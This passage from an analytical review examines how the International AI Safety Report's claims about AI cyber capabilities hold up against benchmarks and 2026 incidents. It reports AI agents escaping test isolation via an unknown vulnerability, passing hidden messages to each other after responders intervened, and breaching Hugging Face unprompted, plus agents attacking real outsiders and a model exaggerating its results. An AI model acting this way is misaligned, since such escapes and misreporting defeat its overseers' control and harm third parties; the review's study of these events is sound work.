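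Other publications repeated the combined version. ComplexDiscovery (2026), a trade site, named the final of DARPA's challenge and said that finding 77% of the planted flaws had put an AI agent in the top 5% of more than 400 teams. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review* repeated "77% of vulnerabilities in real software" and said this "should land heavily" with people responsible for application security. The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report avoided the problem by giving only the ranking.

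The conclusion that the figure was meant to support still holds despite the error. By late 2025, AI systems could find many flaws in realistic programs, and Big Sleep and the 18 unplanned finds showed that some of those flaws were real. But the number readers were most likely to remember was wrong about who had found the flaws and misleading about where they came from.

### Real software in 2026

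Later in 2026, far more evidence came from software that nobody had prepared for a test. Much of it is from Anthropic, which started Project Glasswing on 7 April. The company gives selected partners access to its Claude Mythos models to look for flaws in important software, and it also searches open-source projects itself.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and knew of 629 that had been patched. In late May, the figures had been 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects, with 97 patched. Outside security firms help check the findings before Anthropic discloses them to the maintainers.

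A much larger figure, 37,966, also circulates, but it counts candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. People can't check candidates as fast as Claude produces them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had over 29,000 candidates and had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. So 5,087 is the better figure for judging what the models can do, and 37,966 mostly shows how quickly they produce candidates.

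*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. It found that the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, credited Anthropic with 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers were known to have exploited two of them. VulnCheck also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are genuine, given the duplicates and withdrawals.

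A duplicate is still a real flaw, although the model deserves less credit if somebody else reported it first. VulnCheck describes one such case, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security company AISLE had found, and supplied a fix for, well before Anthropic reported it. The small number of fixes is weak evidence against the findings, because a maintainer may need weeks to deal with a good report. The count is also incomplete. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

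Maintainers' experience is useful evidence because they have no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. A maintainer of radare2, a program analysis tool with more than a million lines of code, writes under the name pancake. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) writes that Anthropic's scanner sent him 372 reports two weeks after he signed up. Each included an input to reproduce the problem, and he spotted no false positives. The Anthropic model found these flaws even though he had run fuzzers and other checking tools on the code for years and had fixed the flaws an OpenAI system found in early 2026. He also notes that Mozilla's Firefox 150, released in April, contained fixes for 271 flaws found by Mythos.

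The maintainers of curl, by contrast, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. A report can describe a real programming mistake that is of no use to an attacker, and a program's maintainers are usually the best judges of that. The proportion of useful reports seems to vary a lot between projects.

The evidence has at least become easier to check. In February 2026, when the latest edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, Anthropic said its models had found more than 500 vulnerabilities, but it described only three. Malcolm (2026) noted in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, that none of the three appeared to have a CVE entry, and wondered about the rest. By November, VulnCheck could examine 7,349 published findings.

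Over the same period, the best models' scores on CyberGym rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. The company describes this as finding vulnerabilities, but in the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues describe CyberGym as a test of whether a model can trigger known ones. The 2025 edition missed the same distinction with Nginx. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported a further improvement in finding vulnerabilities.

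These results make several of the Report's statements out of date. The 2025 edition said that teams of AI agents could find zero-days, "albeit not highly complicated ones", and rated AI's general hacking ability as low to medium. Models now find hundreds of flaws in programs that specialists had searched for years. The 2026 edition said that AI's cyber capabilities had improved "at least in research settings". Within months, that qualification was no longer needed for finding vulnerabilities, since Mozilla was shipping fixes for AI-found flaws by April.

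The 2025 edition's remark that traditional methods "remain dominant" is harder to judge. Anthropic's 0.5% share of CVE entries would suggest that it still holds, but that figure leaves out other companies' AI systems and any vulnerabilities that AI found without being credited. Epoch AI, a research group, found a sharp rise in vulnerabilities published by 21 large software organisations. The group considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the increase, but other causes may have contributed. The old and new methods are also difficult to separate, because the best systems combine a language model with conventional checking tools.

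Nearly all the evidence that outsiders can examine still comes from open-source programs, so it does not refute the 2026 edition's warning that AI's success with readable code may not carry over to systems whose code an attacker cannot see.

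## How well did AI exploit vulnerabilities in tests, and what did the tests miss?

In 2024, AI was still weak at exploiting vulnerabilities. The models covered in the 2025 edition could solve only the easier hacking exercises. By February 2026, an OpenAI model had scored 90% on a test of attacks on real web applications, where the best agents had scored between 13% and 25% a year earlier. Models improved a great deal, but scores on such tests also depend on which tasks researchers choose, how many attempts they allow and what tools they give the model.

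### Cybench and the 11-minute limit

The 2025 edition's most detailed evidence on exploitation came from one set of exercises, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). It contains 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in subjects such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). For each task, an AI agent received the files, typed commands into a computer, read the output and decided what to do next. It had one attempt of 15 rounds at each task and scored only if it produced the flag.

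The researchers measured difficulty by how long the first human team had taken to solve each task in the original competition. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), the most of the eight models. GPT-4o solved five, and o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus solved four each. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

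This result fits the 2025 edition's remark about flaws that take the fastest human teams minutes to find, but the comparison is harsh because it uses the fastest team in a large field. Most entrants would need much longer than 11 minutes for the same task.

The 2025 edition's chart shows the best Cybench score rising from 10% for Claude 3 Opus to 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out three months later. That three-task difference may be partly luck, since GPT-4o solved five tasks when Zhang and colleagues gave it one attempt at each and seven when they gave it three. The caption also wrongly calls the percentages "vulnerability detection rates", because an agent that detected the flaw but failed to get the flag scored nothing.

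### High-school exercises, "zero-days" and 35 minutes

The same chart includes OpenAI's results on its own high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks, where the score rose from 20% to 43%. OpenAI published the figures with its o1 model, which it still rated as low risk for hacking. OpenAI has not released the test, so outsiders can't run it to check the result.

The 2025 edition's claim that teams of AI agents could find zero-days rests on work by Richard Fang and colleagues, in which a supervising agent directs several others, each specialising in one kind of attack. The researchers called the vulnerabilities in their tests "zero-day" because they had not described them to the agents. Finding the flaws without a description is hard, but all of them were already in the public CVE catalogue, so the agents did not discover anything new to the software's makers.

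In a paragraph on hacking in the same section, the International AI Safety Report also says that several models, and pairs of models advising each other, performed about as well as people who had around 35 minutes per task. This comparison needs more correction than the previous one, because it comes from an evaluation on what METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes as "autonomy and AI R&D task suites". Such suites may include some security tasks, but a score for the whole suite doesn't show how well a model hacks.

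The 35-minute figure doesn't conflict with the 11-minute limit from Cybench, which appears two sentences later in the edition, because the two numbers refer to different tasks and different people. The edition omits at this point METR's caution that it could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do.

### "Compete with top human teams"

In October 2025, the First Key Update made the much stronger claim that AI systems can find and patch software flaws and "compete with top human teams in hacking competitions". It cited six references for the whole sentence, but most of them do not support the part about human teams.

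The first source is a 2021 survey of AI-based cyber threats by Kaloudi and Li, which predates ChatGPT. The second is an evaluation published in May 2024 by the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. According to the institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of early 2024 scored just over 10% on apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience, so they were not competing with top teams. The third, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, supports the claim about finding and patching flaws but had no human players. The fourth, a 2025 paper by Ji and colleagues, is about language models in capture-the-flag exercises, but solving such exercises is not enough to show that AI can keep up with the best teams.

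The fifth reference, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), is evidence of weakness. It tested agents on working copies of web applications with 40 critical vulnerabilities from the public catalogue. To succeed, an agent had to do specific damage, such as reading secret files or logging in as the administrator. In the harder setting, it received the application's address and a list of goals. In the easier one, it also received the public description of the flaw.

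With up to five attempts, the best agents, all running on GPT-4o, exploited 13% of the vulnerabilities in the harder setting and 25% in the easier one. (The paper's introduction gives 13% for the easier setting, but its results and conclusion both give 25%.) No human teams took part.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the Cybench researchers' agent software, which exploited only 2.5% of the vulnerabilities, even with a description of each one and five attempts. The same software with GPT-4o had solved between 12.5% and 17.5% of the tasks in Cybench. Zhu and colleagues explain that the software suits puzzles with a clear target, whereas an attacker on a real application has to explore first. This is some of the best evidence from the period that success in capture-the-flag exercises did not carry over to more realistic attacks.

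### The source of the "top 5%"

The remaining reference does support the claim, within limits. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two competitions in March 2025 in which AI agents and human teams worked on the same challenges. Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, which organised the AI side of both events with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Palisade also entered its own agents.

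| Competition | Solved by the best AI agent | Rank among registered teams | Rank as a share of registered teams | Rank as a share of teams that solved anything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 20th of 403 | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 20 of 62 | 859th of 8,129 | 10.6% | 21.5% |

The first row matches the "top 5%" ranking that the key-information box in the 2026 edition mistakenly attributed to DARPA's challenge. The agent that came 20th of 403 was called CAI.

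Of the 403 teams, 245 registered but solved nothing, and some of these may never have started. Among the 158 that solved at least one challenge, the best AI agent was in the top 13%. The challenges were also too easy to separate the leaders. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 out of 20, and the organisers ranked tied teams by speed, so the exact position depended largely on who finished first.

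To make the event easy for AI to enter, the organisers used only cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges, which an agent could solve on its own computer without contacting another machine. Petrov and Volkov found that, on these challenges, the AI agents worked about as fast as the top human teams, some of whose members had years of experience in international competitions. The First Key Update's wording fairly describes that one event.

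The agents did worse in Cyber Apocalypse, which was a broader test. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two of the 62 challenges. About two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its agents for that. CAI's final rank is misleadingly low. *CAI* (2025) reports that it was in 22nd place after three hours, when its developers switched it off. It then dropped to 859th as other teams continued for several days. Nobody knows where it would have finished, since the early challenges may have been the easiest.

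The main text of the 2026 edition gives a more informative pair of results than its summary does. An AI system placed in the top 3% in picoCTF 2025, a competition for high-school students, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, which is for professionals. Readers learn little from a ranking against human teams unless they also know how hard the competition was.

### Why scores can be too high

Both full editions warn that a model may have seen the test during training, which researchers call contamination. People who enter capture-the-flag competitions often publish their solutions online, and a model trained on them can repeat an answer it could not have worked out.

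Zhang and colleagues report a possible case of training data inflating a score in another set of exercises, based on a student competition. Claude 3 scored above the median human team in the 2022 final but got no points in the 2023 final, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 tasks may have been harder, but such a large drop is suspicious.

To reduce contamination in Cybench, Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks, nearly half of them from after December 2023. Most of the models had training data only up to about that time, and almost all of their successes were on newer tasks. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had training data up to April 2024. Contamination is hard to rule out for its 17.5% score, which the 2025 edition quotes as the best result.

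Marking errors can also raise scores, a problem that the Report's cyber sections do not mention. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used tests of AI agents and found mistakes in the design or marking of most of them. In a test of airline customer service, an agent that returned empty answers scored 38%, because some requests were impossible and the marking program counted empty answers to them as correct refusals.

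They also checked CVE-Bench and found that its marking could overstate success by about 33 percentage points. Most of this came from the marking program counting an attack as a success if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run the command. The published scores of 13% and 25% are both smaller than this correction, so the 33 points must come from different runs and can't meaningfully be subtracted from them.

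### Why scores can be too low

Most tests count an attack that almost works as a failure. Both full editions of the report warn that this can hide a danger, since a person might be able to finish what the AI started.

Suppose an AI system tries ten tasks, each with five steps. It completes all five steps on two tasks, four steps on five tasks, and only one step on the other three. It scores 20%, although it has completed 33 of the 50 steps. If a person with some experience can supply the missing step in four of the five tasks it nearly finished, together they solve six tasks, or 60%, and the person has done only four steps.

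Zhang and colleagues measured something similar in Cybench by dividing each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the whole tasks but answered 46.8% of the smaller questions, more than any other model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved nearly twice as many whole tasks, answered 43.9%.

These figures do not mean that o1-preview nearly solved half the tasks, because the questions themselves tell the model what to look for. The step it misses may also be the hardest. In the most difficult task, no model could complete the attack even after a question had pointed it to the right technique. The 2025 edition went further than this evidence when it cited Cybench and added that a human operator "could easily" make use of near misses. Zhang and colleagues did not ask anyone to finish the models' failed attacks.

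Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with directions. With three attempts and its best set of tools, it solved 20% of the tasks alone and 27.5% when it received the smaller questions one by one. It also solved a task that had taken the first human team more than two hours. But the people who wrote the questions already knew the solution, which a real attacker would not.

A low score can also come from weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show all that it can do in a test, by giving it suitable instructions, tools and supporting software. Petrov and Volkov collected cases in which later researchers got much better results than the first ones:

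- Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory attack. Google's researchers raised them to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the agent.
- On InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school exercises, the success rate went from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. Petrov and Volkov attribute both results to GPT-4o, but the test dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from May 2024. If the 40% is from the original paper, some of the rise must be due to a better model.

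In the AI vs. Humans competition, the organisers also underestimated AI agents. They chose 20 challenges, expecting AI to solve about half based on trials with one of their own agents, but most of the agents that entered solved at least 18. The results also suggest that good elicitation does not always take long. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their system, but Palisade finished one place behind them using Claude Code, an ordinary programming assistant, with a set of instructions for this kind of exercise.

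More tools do not always help. In Cybench, access to web search or a more flexible way of entering commands raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score slightly and lowered GPT-4o's. The gains also seem smaller when the testers are already skilled. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models professionally, spent two weeks improving its agent software and raised a leading model's score by nearly ten percentage points, far less than the rise from 40% to 92%. The institute concluded that its results may still understate what models can do.

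Faults in a test can lower scores too. In CVE-Bench, the marking program recognises only eight kinds of damage, so an agent that causes any other kind gets no credit. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that modify their own software, leaves out eight of the 200 tasks in another test because they did not start reliably.

### What a person would have scored

A success rate of 13% could be poor or impressive, depending on how a skilled person would do in the same conditions. The 2025 edition named the lack of comparisons with skilled people as one of the main gaps in the evidence.

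For CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues spent between 5 and 24 hours per vulnerability setting up the application and reproducing an attack that someone else had already described. The agents took about an hour or less per task on average, at a cost of under two dollars. These figures don't show whether the researchers or the agents are better attackers, because the researchers' hours include building the test and the researchers had to succeed every time.

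Petrov and Volkov made a more direct comparison with data from Cyber Apocalypse. They calculated that AI has a 50% chance of solving a challenge that takes a typical human participant about one hour. In their summary, they write that AI can "reliably" solve challenges of that length, which overstates a 50% success rate.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar figure for 2025 models using its own tasks and experts' estimates of how long a person would need. It found that models in early 2023 had an even chance of success only on tasks that would take an expert under ten minutes. That limit doubled about every eight months and had passed an hour by the middle of 2025. The 11 minutes in Cybench is not comparable to these figures because it is the fastest team's time, rather than a typical participant's time or an estimate for one expert.

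### Scores since the 2025 edition

The institute's results cover models released up to October 2025. The best of them completed half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. Success rates were still low in exercises that require several stages of an attack in a row.

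Scores on CVE-Bench rose faster. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in its February 2026 system card, a public document about the model's tests and safeguards. The score covers 34 of the 40 vulnerabilities. Even if the model had failed on the other six, it would have scored about 77%.

Contamination is a greater concern for this score than for the first ones. The vulnerabilities date from May and June 2024, and CVE-Bench has been public since March 2025, so a 2026 model may have been trained on text about both. OpenAI may also have used better agent software than Zhu and colleagues, whose agents were limited to 30 rounds per task. The rise from 13% therefore does not measure progress in the model alone.

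A newer test avoids some of these problems, but it measures defence. In *CWE-bench* (October 2026), agents must find and repair flaws in real software without knowing the type or location of the flaws. With up to four attempts, the best agent succeeded in 198 of 250 tasks, or 79%. The three leading agents together solved 226, because each solved some tasks that the others could not. The ranking of the agents also changed with the programming language and the type of flaw, so a test that covers only a few types can rank the wrong agent first. CVE-Bench has this weakness because it covers only web applications.

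Even after generous allowances for contamination and better software, the scores show that the 2025 edition's description is mostly out of date. That edition reported "low to moderate success" at hacking and said models struggled with anything complex. A model can now break into most of a set of applications with critical vulnerabilities.

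## Can AI carry out a whole cyberattack without people?

Until late 2025, nobody had publicly shown that AI could carry out a whole cyberattack without people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. By December 2026, OpenAI's newest models had taken over a well-secured simulated company network in every run they finished. Both came after the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI "cannot yet" execute cyberattacks autonomously. There is much less evidence that criminals or governments have launched such attacks on purpose.

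### What "autonomous" means here

For decades, some attacks have run without people. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, and some ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, spreads through a network on its own once attackers release it. But this software follows a fixed script, and people usually survey the network and find a way in first. The 2025 edition describes that entry phase as technically challenging and prone to failure. It was not yet known whether AI could do this part too, and change its plan when something didn't work.

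The 2025 edition said that "published systems have not yet autonomously executed real-world intrusions". That claim excludes models that companies keep to themselves and attacks on simulated networks, and both exclusions became important in 2026.

Neither full edition defines "autonomous" in its cyber section. The 2026 edition uses "semiautonomous" for an incident in which people stepped in only at critical decision points, so a fully autonomous attack is presumably one in which nobody steps in after it starts. Somebody would still have to build the system, give it a goal and pay for the computing.

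### Why long attacks fail

The 2025 edition attributed AI's difficulty with carrying out whole attacks to the lack of feedback, the need for precision, and the many difficult subtasks involved. The number of steps alone makes the task much harder.

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and an AI agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the attack, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 90% per step it would finish 12% of its attacks, and at 99% it would finish 82%, so a small improvement on single steps can look like a sudden jump in the share of attacks completed.

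The result also depends on what happens after a mistake:

| What happens when a step fails | Chance of finishing all 20 steps |
| --- | --- |
| The attack ends | 36% |
| A person repairs the first failure, but a second one ends the attack | 74% |
| The agent notices each failure and can try that step once more | 95% |

The second row helps explain why the First Key Update called collaboration between people and AI the main near-term threat. In this example, the chance of success doubles when a person steps in once.

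The third row shows why recovering from mistakes matters. The 2026 edition lists three typical failures of AI systems in long attacks: they execute irrelevant commands, lose track of the operation's state, and fail to recover from simple errors without help. An agent that has lost track of which machines it controls may not notice that a step has failed, in which case being able to retry doesn't help.

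Real attacks are more complicated than this calculation because one misunderstanding can spoil several steps at once, and some mistakes can't be undone. For example, entering too many wrong passwords may lock an account or alert the security team.

### Laboratory networks in 2025

In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (2025), Brian Singer and colleagues built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines and tested whether language models could carry out whole attacks on them. The models had to get in, move from one machine to another and steal data. When they had to write their own commands, none fully succeeded on any network.

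The researchers then put a layer of ordinary software between the model and the network. The model chose a general action, such as scanning part of the network, and the software carried it out and tracked what the attack had achieved. With this help, models completed attacks on nine of the ten networks.

This result supports the 2026 edition's list of failures, since the models did much better once other software handled the details and the record-keeping. But it also weakens the conclusion that AI systems could not carry out long attacks, because a model combined with such software is also an AI system. The networks were simulated, and experts had to write the software first, but a capable attacker could write such software too.

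The First Key Update relied partly on a 2025 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). ISMS.online, a compliance software company, quotes the assessment as calling a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" unlikely before 2027. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a probability of roughly 25 to 35%.

### The campaign that Anthropic reported

The 2026 edition's one example of a nearly autonomous attack comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic wrote that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them.

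This was a real attack by a malicious actor. People chose the targets, built a system that split the operation into small tasks, and told Claude it was doing defensive work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI then did 80 to 90% of the work, including surveying networks, finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, such as to approve moving from surveying a target to attacking it, or to decide which data to take.

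Those few decisions may have mattered more than their share of the work suggests, because the 90% done by AI may not have included the hardest parts. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

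Outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other security teams normally use to look for the same intruder, or explain how it had measured the 80 to 90%. It also had to correct its first version, which said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Critics pointed out that the attackers broke into few of the 30 targets and that attackers had long used other software to automate much of their work.

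The 2026 edition attributes the percentage to "one AI developer" and mentions none of these doubts. Its conclusion holds even if they are justified, because it counts the incident as semi-autonomous. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, is less careful and describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI".

### Simulated networks in 2026

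The UK AI Security Institute tests AI on whole attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its first range for this purpose, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, about two months after the latest edition of the Report came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

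A newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts a few weeks later. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results, and also that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

A model may need to improve only slightly at each step to double its chance of finishing. If the 32 steps are independent, a 30% chance of finishing corresponds to 96.3% reliability per step, and a 60% chance corresponds to 98.4%, a difference of about two percentage points. More computing also helped. The institute capped the text a model could process in each attempt, and models were still making progress when they reached the cap.

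These results did not yet contradict the 2026 edition, which said that AI could not "reliably" execute long attacks, because three successes in ten are not reliable. The simulated attacks also started with access to the network already in place. Nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

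Booz Allen tested the missing phase in August 2026. With a stolen employee password, Anthropic's Claude Mythos took administrator control of the consultancy's test network on every attempt. It also broke in from outside without a password, which no other model did, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen based its scores on network and security logs instead of the model's own account. This was sensible, because Claude had often exaggerated in 2025. The consultancy sells cybersecurity services and uses the results to argue for more American spending on AI for attack and defence, so it has an interest in alarming findings.

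The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The institute gave the network stronger security controls and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not plant a way for the attacker to take it over.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
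| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

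According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models, without human help, found routes that the institute's staff had not built in. They also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. The 2026 edition said AI systems lacked this kind of recovery from errors.

The test still favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, so a member of the public could not expect the same help from the released model. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs also don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time would have about a 7% chance of the same result.

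Even at 80%, though, the model would carry out long attacks reliably by any ordinary standard. Zero Energy therefore contradicts the 2026 edition's statement that AI systems cannot do this, at least for networks that nobody is actively defending. It does not show that the statement was wrong in February, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from later that year, failed every attempt.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

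Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent acting on its own had attacked its systems "end to end". The company said it had stopped the intrusion. It did not yet know whose agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

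OpenAI describes the incident in a technical report. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit vulnerabilities. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public, also took part.

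The agents escaped through a service that OpenAI had provided so they could install software. They found a vulnerability that the service's maker did not know about and used it to reach the internet. They then searched Hugging Face for material that would help them solve their test tasks. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.

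The next day, an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's production systems. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the programs that process users' datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and taken passwords for internal services. They also copied private files belonging to a hacking test. The attack therefore covered every stage, from finding a way in to stealing data.

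OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents earlier. In May, agents had begun leaving messages for each other in the software service, and an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that it could continue. The agents overloaded the service on 4 July. Responders then discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the holes they knew about and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. The next day, the agents found another way to exchange messages.

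None of these people chose Hugging Face as a target, approved a step of the attack or corrected an agent's mistakes. In that respect, the intrusion was more autonomous than the kind of attack the 2026 edition discussed, in which a person would at least choose the target. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The agents also got around the problem of compounding errors. Many separate test runs contributed to the intrusion, and agents used passwords and methods that others had found. If one agent failed, another could continue from the same point. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log, and OpenAI acknowledges many unsuccessful attempts. Such a group can complete a long attack even if each agent often fails, so the unreliability of AI noted in the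 2026 edition was less reassuring than it seemed.

The evidence for this attack is stronger than for the 2025 campaign. The victim recorded the attack and described it as autonomous before knowing where it came from. OpenAI had an incentive to play the incident down, but it published a detailed account and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

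The 2026 edition's statement that fully autonomous attacks "have not been reported" is now out of date because of the intrusion, but this doesn't show that it was wrong when published. It is less clear whether the intrusion contradicts the 2025 edition's wording, which covered only published systems, because the main model was never released. But a GPT-5.6 agent also ran code on one of Hugging Face's production systems, using a method that another agent had already found. OpenAI had published that model, although the version available to customers had safeguards that the test version lacked.

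### Other tests that reached real systems

As in the Hugging Face case, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of that summer's cases, the models used basic means such as login details left exposed.

All of these were tests, and no malicious actor was involved. They are weaker evidence of what AI can do than the Hugging Face case, because breaking in with an exposed password is much easier than finding new vulnerabilities and taking over a large network. Still, an easy method may be all an attacker needs. The incidents happened months after the 2026 edition came out, so they can't show that its wording was wrong at the time.

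In a separate incident at the AI Security Institute, staff had deliberately given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, agents used that access against real people and systems outside their task. In its first account of the incident, the institute called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests in response. It tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

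### Attackers who mean to do harm

The 2026 edition focused mainly on people who want to cause damage, and the evidence that they have carried out fully autonomous attacks is weak. The consultancy Booz Allen writes that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had "reportedly deployed autonomous capabilities" against several government organisations in an Asian country. If people played no part after the start, this would be the first deliberate attack to directly contradict the 2026 edition's wording. But Booz Allen makes this claim in one sentence and doesn't say what the AI did alone. On the same page, it says AI carries out "much of an intrusion" while people make the critical decisions, which the 2026 edition already called semi-autonomous.

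There is better evidence that attackers are handing more of the work to AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Security teams built software that uses AI agents to test their own networks, and attackers are using it on other people's. The NCSC says these tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts, but it has found that they exploit only familiar weaknesses.

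Defenders can easily detect the tools because they are noisy, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be quieter. An agent that sets off alarms can succeed on a simulated network where nobody is watching and still fail against a company with a competent security team. The AI Security Institute plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would test this directly.

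## What evidence did the reports have of real attackers using AI?

Most of the evidence that real attackers were using AI came from companies. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite 19 sources on how attackers use AI and how attacks are changing, and they mark 15 of those with an asterisk as company work. The evidence establishes that attackers use AI, but most of the cases involve writing text or code. Few involve finding or exploiting a vulnerability, which is what most of the tests measured.

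### Similar uses in every edition

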